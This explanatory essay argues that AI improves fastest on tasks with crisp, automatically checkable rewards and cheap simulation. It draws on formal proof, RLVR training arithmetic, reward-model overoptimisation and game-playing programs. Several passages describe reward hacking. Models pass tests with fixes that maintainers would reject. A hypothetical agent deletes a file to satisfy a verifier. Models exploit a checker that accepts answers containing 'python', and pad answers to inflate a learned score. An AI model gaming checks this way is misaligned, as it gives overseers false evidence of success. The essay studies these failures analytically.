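# Why AI capability gains arrive first where reward is crisp and simulation is cheap

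## What are a crisp reward and a cheap simulation?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced unevenly. Programs beat the best human players at board games long before they could hold a useful conversation, and systems that now prove hard theorems and write working software tend to be less dependable at strategy or advice. One explanation is that a program can improve without human demonstrations if it can attempt a task millions of times and get an undisputed score after every attempt. This kind of training requires a crisp reward and a cheap simulation. A *crisp reward* is a score that a computer can calculate by itself and nobody can dispute, though it may still differ from what people want. A *cheap simulation* is an environment, usually software, in which a system can restart a task and run many attempts in parallel at low cost, with results that hold in the real task.

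Proving a stated theorem comes close to having both a crisp reward and a cheap simulation. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of an argument. A person reading nonstop at one line every two seconds would need more than a year to finish it. The communities around Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The fastest independent checker took under four minutes on 64 processor threads to check the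 whole exported proof, according to Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Another example is advising a city on whether to pay for public preschool. Boston had more applicants than places and assigned the places by lottery, which amounts to an experiment. *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston* (Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters, 2023) uses the lotteries of 1997 to 2003 to compare children who got a seat with similar children who did not. Preschool made children more likely to go to college but had no detectable effect on state test scores. MIT News' summary, *Study*, reports that on-time college enrolment rose by 8.3 percentage points, and quotes Pathak's warning that a judgment based on results up to third grade would have given "a totally misleading picture". A child who started at four in 1997 could not reach college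 before about 2011, and the city could not repeat the same child's schooling without preschool to compare the results.

Not everyone would have accepted an earlier verdict either. Children's Institute's *Boston Study Findings Support Continued Investment in Public Preschool* quotes an MIT research group on an older dispute in which some analysts took flat test scores to mean that preschool programmes were ineffective, while others thought medium-term scores were a poor measure of them. The advice might take only an afternoon to write, far less time than the proof took, but it is harder to judge.

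### Scores, examples and judges

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a system makes attempts and receives a score for each, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score comes from a *verifier*, which is whatever determines if an attempt succeeded. The type of verifier depends on the subject. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists proof checkers for mathematics, unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code and inspect the result) for software, database lookup for factual questions, and win or loss for games.

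*Imitation* needs no score, because the system learns to predict examples that people produced, such as the next word of an essay or a strong player's next move. It can become very capable this way, but the examples alone don't show it when a move the player never considered would have been better.

Developers use a compromise between these for work that no program can grade. They ask people to rate or compare outputs, train a *reward model* to predict those ratings, and use the predictions as the score. Luv Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, says that imitating examples teaches a language model form, training against a learned judge teaches it taste, and training against a program teaches it judgment. The last method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced it by keeping the existing recipe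 for learning from human feedback and replacing the reward model with a verification function.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, automatic checks give a less noisy signal than learned judges, but successes may be rare, and the checks usually capture "only a narrow notion of quality". The survey therefore treats checks and judges as complements.

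### Wei's law and Karpathy's conditions

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, started from the observation that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to verify. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and some tasks run the other way: anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, and finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Five properties make a task verifiable in this sense:

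1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: a check takes seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many checks can run at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

One of Wei's examples has all five. The task is to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses a sophisticated kind of guess-and-check, worked on problems of this type. A program can test a packing for overlaps and measure the outer hexagon, so it can rank any two valid packings by size.

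Wei uses "proportional" loosely, offering no unit of verifiability and no measurement of the slope. The supporting evidence is that the field has solved most of its popular benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems, and that these are easy to verify. But Wei also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the sample contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. Most benchmarks mark an answer simply right or wrong, which complicates the fifth property. Wei's remedy is to average over many examples, which gives a system a graded score but does not show which of two wrong answers to the same problem came closer.

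Wei's point that people can make a task verifiable by doing some of the work in advance is probably more useful. An answer key lets anyone mark a competition problem at a glance, and enough test cases let a website of programming exercises mark any submission without a person reading the code. This preparation is done once, and every later check takes almost no work.

Andrej Karpathy reached a similar position in *Verifiability* (November 2025) by comparing AI with older software. Hand-written programs automated tasks that people could spell out as a procedure, such as bookkeeping, while trained neural networks automate tasks that people can verify. This is because training searches for a network that does well against a stated objective. Karpathy argues that how far an AI can practise a task depends on whether the environment is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts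 are possible) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). Where the environment lacks these properties, developers must hope that skill carries over from other tasks or fall back on "weaker means like imitation".

The two lists only partly overlap. Wei treats being able to verify a solution as equivalent to being able to build an RL environment. All five of Wei's properties concern judging a finished attempt, while two of Karpathy's three conditions concern making attempts.

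### Why the two conditions come apart

A drug trial shows why the ease of making attempts should be considered separately from the crispness of the reward. Before the first patient enrols, the investigators fix an endpoint, such as survival at five years, and a rule for comparing the groups. This leaves little to argue about when the data arrive, so the reward is about as crisp as rewards get in medicine. But each attempt is very expensive, takes years, and exposes people to risk.

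Poetry has the opposite problem. A language model can write a thousand sonnets in minutes, and a program can count the syllables. In *AI came for work that is easy to grade*, Mark Neely (2026) relays an argument by Robert Peake, a software engineer and poet, that a poem can be graded for form but not for quality. Peake considers parenting a more extreme case, hugely valuable and impossible to grade.

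| | Cheap trials | Costly trials |
|---|---|---|
| **Crisp reward** | Proving a stated theorem; winning at chess; packing hexagons | Testing a drug against a fixed endpoint |
| **Vague reward** | Writing a poem | Advising a city on schools; raising a child |

The cells mark the ends of two scales, and tasks can move along them. A good enough computer model of the human body would shift drug testing to the left, but a simulation helps only if its results hold outside it. Chess and formal proof don't have this problem, because chess has the same rules in software as on a physical board, and a proof that passes the checker during training is also valid outside training.

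Even in software, a suitable environment takes work to build. *UI-Mate* (2026), a project that trains agents to operate ordinary computer programs through the screen, lists what a usable training task needs besides an instruction and a machine to run it on: a fixed starting state, a completed state that a reference solution can reach, and an executable verifier *R* such that *R*(start) = 0 and *R*(completed) = 1. Writing such tasks by hand is laborious because the instruction, set-up and score must all agree, so the project automated the process.

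### Five ways for a task to be hard to check

A task can be hard to check for several reasons. *Benchmarking real work* separates tasks with unclear goals from tasks with clear goals but success that is hard to establish. A finer division helps predict when capability gains will arrive, because each obstacle has a different solution.

Some tasks are hard to check only because checking is expensive. A competent person could verify every statement in a long essay, but it might take longer than writing the essay did. Paying for careful readers solves this, as does anything that makes careful reading cheaper, including AI judges good enough to trust. If AI improves early at any hard-to-check tasks, it will most likely be these.

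Money helps less when a check is slow. Nobody can grade a strategy memo on the day it is written, but six months later some of its predictions have come true and others have failed. Developers can wait, or train on old questions whose answers are already known. They can also use an early indicator in place of the late outcome, but the indicator can mislead. In Boston, state test scores were available years before college enrolment data and missed the effect that appeared in enrolment.

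People disagree about what counts as success in contested tasks, and better measurement does not resolve the disagreement. One parent may care most about reading scores and another about whether a child stays out of trouble. A developer can quickly get a crisp reward by choosing one side's measure, but the two sides will still disagree.

Some work is beyond the judge's competence. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, considers giving human raters an AI assistant to help them evaluate answers. Testing whether the assistant helps requires tasks that come from the real world, that people cannot judge unaided, but that have a known answer. The last two requirements conflict, since a known answer usually means that somebody could already judge the task. Formal proof avoids this conflict where it exists. For example, people could trust the checkers'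 verdict on 17 million lines without understanding them.

Finally, some tests are unsafe to run. In *AI safety seems hard to measure*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky wishes that AI safety research could look like car safety research, where engineers run a test and, if it goes badly, try building the system another way and test again. Engineers can crash a car with a dummy in the seat, but they can't safely give a powerful AI control of an electricity grid to find out whether it would abuse that control. Testing it on a replica is safer, but the result is only reliable if the AI would behave the same way on the real grid, which is a good part of what the engineers wanted to know. AI may well improve last at problems that require unsafe tests.

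Real tasks combine these obstacles. School policy is slow, expensive and contested, so removing one obstacle leaves the other two. Whether a task can be checked also depends partly on the models attempting it. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving one task, reproducing a piece of research, to 12 models released over three years. The oldest models came nowhere near a correct result, so a verifier would have had no partial success to score. Anyone judging by those models could have concluded that the task was impossible to verify.

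### An easy score and the right score

People often describe the tasks where AI does well as "easy to specify". Karpathy uses "specify" for procedures, meaning that someone can write down how to do the job. Applied to goals, "easy to specify" can mean either that *a* score is easy to write or that *the right* score is. Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include mathematics, code and the time people spend watching videos. Watch time is easy to compute, but it may not measure anything that viewers would choose for themselves.

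The *proxy gap* is the difference between what a score measures and what the people who set it want. Wei's list partly obscures this gap. "Low noise" there means that the check tracks the quality of the solution, but a check can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Wei also suggests that any layperson can quickly verify whether a site like Instagram works, but a layperson who sees the photographs load can't tell whether the site leaks passwords.

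Mathematics has a proxy gap too. A proof checker verifies that a proof proves the formal statement, but people must check that the statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who work in Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as well-formed but that is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, whereas Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert spots that at once, but other statements are much harder to read. The formal version of the classification of finite simple groups rests on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code, around 38 came with code that did not state the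 paper's main result. The Riemann proof was easier to trust because its statement was already in Lean's library, where experts had vetted it.

In software the gap is wider. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real programming problems that a computer scores by running tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluator METR had four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, review 296 AI-written fixes without knowing their source. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for the maintainers' own inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of human fixes that the projects had merged). Some rejected fixes were badly written, and others broke something else or failed to solve the problem. The agents had one try and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so METR does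 not present the result as a limit on ability, but it is strong evidence about the score. Tests can also reject solutions that work, because programmers often write them to confirm one particular change, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out.

*UI-Mate* devotes its second stage of construction to checking that the verifier captures the instruction, beyond agreeing with the reference solution. Suppose the instruction is to rename a file, and the verifier looks for the new name in the folder. The starting state scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1, as required, but an agent that deletes the file and saves an empty one under the new name also scores 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the key advantage of RLVR as the absence of a flawed reward model, and names a single remaining way to fail, a solution that passes the check without being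 correct. This failure alone can spoil a run. Verma mentions one in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

The distinction matters more for the pace of AI if systems learn to choose good scores more slowly than they learn to raise them. *AI Takeoff*, by the LessWrong writer ronbodkin (2026), models AI research around that uncertainty. In the model, AI's judgment about which small experiments will still work at full scale improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, because experiments supply the answer. Its judgment about whether a metric tracks real value improves by only half a standard deviation. On those assumptions, AI outperforms top experts in February 2029. If both improve by three standard deviations, the date moves to June 2027. The slower rate, which is assumed rather than measured, accounts for the entire twenty-month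 difference.

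## Why do they make learning faster?

Crisp rewards and cheap attempts speed up learning mostly for reasons of arithmetic, and a single step of training shows most of them.

### One training step

Many openly published reasoning models learned through a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which became popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model. The method takes one problem and samples a group of attempts from the model, often 8 or 16. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Each attempt then gets an *advantage*, which compares it with the rest of its group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, give the formula:

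advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the success has an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. Training then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the successful attempt more likely, and every token in the failures slightly less likely, in proportion to the advantage. If eight of the 16 had succeeded, the advantages would be only +1 and −1, so a rare success gets a much bigger push than a routine one.

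*BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) explains that all the tokens in an attempt share one advantage. Training therefore reinforces a useful step and a pointless detour equally if they appear in the same correct solution. A rule called clipping limits how much any token's probability can rise or fall in one update, so that one lucky attempt cannot drastically change the model. The updated model then generates the next group of attempts.

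### Why the task must lie within reach

When all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. The model learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures, and the chance of getting such a group depends on how often the model already succeeds.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of both outcomes in 16 attempts | Chance in 1,000 attempts |
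|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.1% |

When a model's success rate on a problem is 1 in 1,000, more than 98% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success and leave the model unchanged. If attempts are cheap enough to run 1,000 per problem, the chance of at least one success is 63%. A group of 16 offers about the same chance only if the model's success rate is 1 in 16. Cheap attempts therefore let training start on problems where success is about 60 times rarer.

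When a model succeeds once in a million attempts, giving it more attempts is a poor solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that problems at the edge of a model's ability most need new reasoning but supply no successful reasoning to reinforce. Its remedy is a curriculum. Another is partial credit, which Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested in *RL Grokking Recipe* on puzzles modelled on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about building factories that sort robots. They invented a new programming language for the puzzles so that no model could have seen solutions. A small model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, failed every puzzle in one group even with 128 attempts at each.

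Training on pass or fail alone produced no improvement, as the formula predicts. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. The model improved, but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no program passing every test. Next, they switched that partly trained model back to pass or fail. For about 450 more steps it fully solved fewer than 1% of puzzles, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%. The partial credit had made full solutions just common enough for pass-or-fail training to reinforce them.

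### What a trial costs

A million one-second checks spread over 1,000 machines take about 17 minutes, while a million six-week experiments spread over 1,000 laboratories take about 115 years. The attempts being checked also need computer time, so a real training run takes longer than 17 minutes, but still far less than 115 years.

More laboratories would help less than one might expect, because the training steps have to run one after another. Attempts within a step can run at the same time, but each step uses attempts from the model that the previous step produced. The Manufactoria experiment used 768 attempts per step by default, so the 450 steps before the breakthrough took about 350,000 attempts. With one-second checks and enough machines, checking them would take under eight minutes. With six-week experiments, it would take about 52 years, even with a laboratory for each of the 768 attempts,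 and extra funding couldn't shorten an experiment that has to wait for cells to grow. Wei argues that progress has been faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster there, and the calculation supports that.

### Why harder tasks need stricter verifiers

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 1% of attempts are correct, then out of 10,000 attempts it accepts 100 correct answers and 99 wrong ones, so about half of the accepted answers are right. On a harder task, where only 0.1% of attempts are correct, the same verifier accepts 10 correct answers and about 100 wrong ones, so only about 9% are right. For nine in ten accepted answers to be right, a verifier can accept no more than about one in 900 wrong answers on the easier task and one in 9,000 on the harder one.

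The damage depends on which wrong answers the verifier accepts. If its mistakes are random, a correct attempt earns a reward every time and any particular wrong attempt earns one only 1% of the time, so over many groups correct attempts still earn more reward. Gupta and Joshi describe this with a quantity *J*, which is 1 minus the rate of wrongly accepted answers minus the rate of wrongly rejected ones. The average learning signal is proportional to *J*, which is 0.99 in the example, so the signal shrinks by only 1%. In one of the studies they survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Other models are more fragile, and a Llama model (Meta's open family) collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%.

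Verifier mistakes do far more harm when the model can reproduce them. If the wrong answers that get through all share a feature, the model can earn reward by producing that feature. On the harder task, answers with the feature start out ten times as common as correct ones. In another experiment in the survey, the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean verifier. So the rule that harder tasks need stricter verifiers applies mainly to repeatable mistakes.

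Verifiers can also get worse as tasks get harder. One verifier without an answer key rejected 49% of the correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. In mathematics, the usual answer-checking programs err mostly by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the answers these programs accept are right, although they miss 7% to 14% of correct ones. Wrong rejections slow learning, but they don't teach the model to exploit the checker.

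### Why a learned score wears out

Reward models usually learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets out, the reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time, whatever the two scores are.

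In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when training heavily optimises such a score. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, which gave them a standard that training did not optimise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises their finding that the gold reward rises roughly with the square root of *K* and then declines, where *K* measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. While the gold reward is rising, doubling the gain requires roughly four times the distance. After the peak, the optimised score keeps improving while the gold reward falls.

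The decline happens because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers. Early in training, there are real improvements to make, and they raise both scores. As these run out, the easiest way left to raise the reward model's score is to exploit its errors, so training favors answers that it overrates. Length is a common example. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that users tend to prefer longer answers and that reward models pick up this bias. A model can then keep raising its score by adding words after they stop helping readers.

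The usual protection is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, which amounts to stopping before the peak. Developers can also collect fresh comparisons on the new outputs and retrain the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows the problem, but that each round gains less than the last. It is still unsettled how much further training can go with a given amount of human feedback. Gao and colleagues varied the amount but found no explicit law, and the 2026 follow-up treats distance and feedback as separate budgets to look for one. The gold standard in the original experiment was also a model, so the peak as judged by real people could come earlier or later.

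A proof checker doesn't have this problem. It applies the same rules to a strange proof as to a familiar one, so developers can keep training against it as long as the model keeps improving. This may be the largest advantage of a crisp reward over a learned one, if the program checks the right thing.

### How much a pass or fail can teach

Despite these advantages, each pass-or-fail score carries very little information. It provides at most one bit, and reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the average is about 0.011 bits, because the result is nearly always the expected failure. A million attempts supply at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photograph.

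The score is also coarse. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that with eight attempts per problem, the measured success rate can change only in steps of one eighth. A problem the model solves once in 20 attempts and one it solves once in 1,000 will both usually score zero out of eight. Partial credit helps a little, since a program run on 20 tests can get 21 different scores, which carry up to 4.4 bits of information.

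Imitation gives a model far more feedback per answer. In an experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the RL-trained model's answers averaged about 6,500 tokens. A model that imitates a worked solution of that length gets feedback on its prediction of each token, while a model that writes its own solution gets one score for the whole answer. This suggests that RLVR should be good at choosing among things a model can already do and slow at teaching it anything else.

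### Does the training create new abilities?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem to test whether training only makes existing abilities more reliable. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 1% chance of success on one attempt therefore has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, it should raise pass@1 and leave pass@256 roughly unchanged.

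The RLVR-trained models won at small *k*, but as *k* grew the base models caught up and overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead. The researchers read a base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions, did add new abilities, as the difference in information would predict. The paper was a best-paper runner-up at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

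The Manufactoria result is the clearest counterexample, since that model went from no successes in 128 attempts to solving nearly everything. Other replies suggest that RL can build new skills out of old ones. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and found that trained models could handle longer puzzles and solution structures not seen in training. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) adds the condition that RL combines skills when the model has the components, and otherwise only amplifies existing ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in RL training and present by the end.

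Chen and colleagues question the measure. Once a model has solved a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated chance of solving it within 256 is practically 100%, so more training on that problem can't raise pass@256 and can only narrow the range of solutions the model tries. In their run, the last three-quarters of training raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some previously unsolvable problems became solvable, but a larger number became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no successes so far, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The rule that a model learns nothing from a group of failures applies only when the group mean is subtracted. Chen and colleagues score a failure as −1, so training without the subtraction can still steer a model away from what failed.

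Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, come closest to reconciling the two sides. They trained copies of a small model on easy problems, hard problems or a full mixture, and gave each copy 128 attempts per test problem. On olympiad problems, the base model solved 68.8%, and the copies solved 66.4% after training on easy problems, 67.9% after the mixture and 69.9% after hard problems. The gain from hard problems is small, and on one of the other two test sets the copy trained on them scored slightly below the base model. But that copy kept improving on problems the base model had never solved while it slowly forgot easy ones, so an average over both kinds hides its new abilities.

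Even so, evidence from late 2026 suggests that ordinary RLVR changes a model very little. Zhang and colleagues had a base model answer problems from AIME, an American math competition, but substituted the RL-trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that the training changes which outputs the model produces but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

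The dispute is now mostly about when training produces new abilities. Pass-or-fail training on familiar problems mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, and sometimes makes the model less likely to find rarer solutions. It can produce new abilities when the model has the component skills and something, such as partial credit, leads it to a first success. Most of these tests used small open models, so they don't establish the limits of the much larger training runs at leading companies.

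The distinction between greater reliability and new ability matters less for long tasks. Suppose a task has 200 steps, all of which must go right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish it about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises that figure to 99%, the model would finish about once in seven or eight attempts, without needing a new ability for any single step. Real models can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the actual difference is less extreme, but a gain in reliability can still look exactly like a new capability to anyone who sees only the finished work.

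### When random rewards work

If training mainly brings out what a model already has, the reward might hardly need to be correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the verifier's rewards with random ones. This raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Random and incorrect rewards usually had no effect on Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

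Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards strengthened a habit the Qwen model already had. It often worked through problems by writing computer code that it could not run, and it was right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. Under random rewards, the share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%. They attribute this rise to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. With a common setting, an update can multiply the probability by at most 1.2. A token at 1% can therefore rise only to 1.2%, but a token at 90% never reaches its limit, because no probability can exceed 100%. As a result, random updates tend to strengthen whatever a model already does most.

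Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, generated new arithmetic problems and found that only accurate rewards gave steady gains on them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also finds signs of memorisation in Qwen models and none in Llama or OLMo. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a simpler objection, that several RL papers, including this one, understated how well the models did before training. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage and the other rewards changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

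But contamination can't fully explain these gains. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems and copies of an OLMo model saved at successive stages of its original training. Early copies barely improved even with correct rewards, and later ones improved only with correct rewards. Copies from the final stage, when developers add selected high-quality material, sometimes improved with random rewards as well. One of these started at 13.5% and reached 80% in the best of 16 runs, but the average gain across those runs was only 4.5 points. Random rewards can occasionally help, but less reliably than correct ones.

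Mao and colleagues also found two copies that both scored 3.5%, but when trained with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% at best and the other reached 55%. What a model can learn from a crisp reward therefore depends heavily on what it has already learned by imitation, which may not be apparent from its current score.

Gupta and Joshi still list the cause of the random-reward gains as an open question. They advise researchers to run a random-reward comparison, use test problems newer than the model, and try more than one model family. The last matters most for judging the published evidence on RLVR, because 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that train a model use Qwen.

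## Did games, proteins and robots follow this order?

Systems built for a single domain are a cleaner test of these ideas than language models. Their builders chose the score, the source of practice and any human examples separately, so it is easier to see what each contributed.

### Board games

Arthur Samuel made a large part of the argument in 1959. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, he chose checkers partly because a learning program needs a definite goal and definite, known rules. He noted that many economically important problems don't have such rules.

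Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead and rated positions with a weighted sum of features. After each move it compared its earlier rating with the one it got by looking ahead, and changed the weights to bring the two closer. This gave it feedback throughout the game, but that feedback came largely from its own ratings. It could have made the ratings agree perfectly by rating something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Samuel prevented this by making sure that having more pieces than the opponent always raised the rating. After a test series of only 28 games, the program was approaching the standard of "a better-than-average player".

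TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, tied the same idea to the actual result of the game. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the rule for changing the network's weights *w* after each move:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k)

*Y* is the network's prediction of the result, and α sets the size of each change. The sum runs over every position *k* so far, and ∇*Y*(*k*) measures how each weight affected the prediction there. If the predicted chance of winning rises from 60% to 70%, the rule raises the predictions for earlier positions too, and λ sets how far back the correction reaches. After the last move, the real outcome replaces the next prediction, so one score at the end of a game can improve the program's judgment of the whole game.

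A network that received only the raw board position played 200,000 games against itself and matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program. Neurogammon had learned from expert games and won a computer championship in 1989. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's handmade features to the network. The lecture notes *TD-Gammon* put the eventual total at 1.5 million games. The finished program lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point. Top players also adopted one of its opening moves.

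Chess and Go have equally clear results and are equally easy to simulate, but this method took more than twenty years longer to beat the best players and programs in those games. Tesauro anticipated some of the reasons. Dice push a backgammon program into varied positions and help ensure that even random games end. Without dice, a program teaching itself may explore only a narrow set of positions. A crisp reward and easy simulation make a task suitable for this method, but they don't determine how soon it will work.

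Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by a different method, combining a fast search with a scoring formula that people had built by hand. It still needed a simulator, because a program can only look ahead if it can try moves on an internal board.

### What AlphaGo Zero did without people

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its training loop in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A neural network suggests moves and predicts the winner. Before each move, a search guided by the network explores 1,600 continuations and usually finds better moves than the network first suggested. Training then brings the network's suggestions closer to the search's choices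 and its predictions closer to the actual result. The improved network then makes the next search better.

Pass-or-fail training provides little information, but the search partly makes up for this by also supplying recommended move probabilities for every position in a game. Because simulating Go takes little compute, AlphaGo Zero got better feedback from each game as well as more games.

After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11. Master had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

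Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. The imitator was stronger at first and remained better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. Because the two networks shared a design but learned differently, this is about the best evidence there is that a crisp reward can take a system past the limits of imitation.

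AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board. The score was −1, 0 or +1, to allow for draws. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report these figures:

| Game | Practice games | Full training time | Time to overtake an earlier program |
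|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | under 2 hours (Elmo) |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |

In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero lost none to Stockfish and eight to Elmo, and beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40. The short training times depended on 5,000 specialised chips, which produced about 1,360 chess games a second. Someone who played ten games a day for 60 years would finish about 220,000, as many as AlphaZero played in under three minutes.

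Programmers had found some of these games harder than others. Shogi programs began to beat human champions long after chess programs did, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, says that no scientist could find successful rules of thumb for Go. These differences mattered much less once a program could learn from results. How hard it is for people to write rules for a task is therefore a poor guide to how hard the task is for RL.

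### Longer games with hidden information

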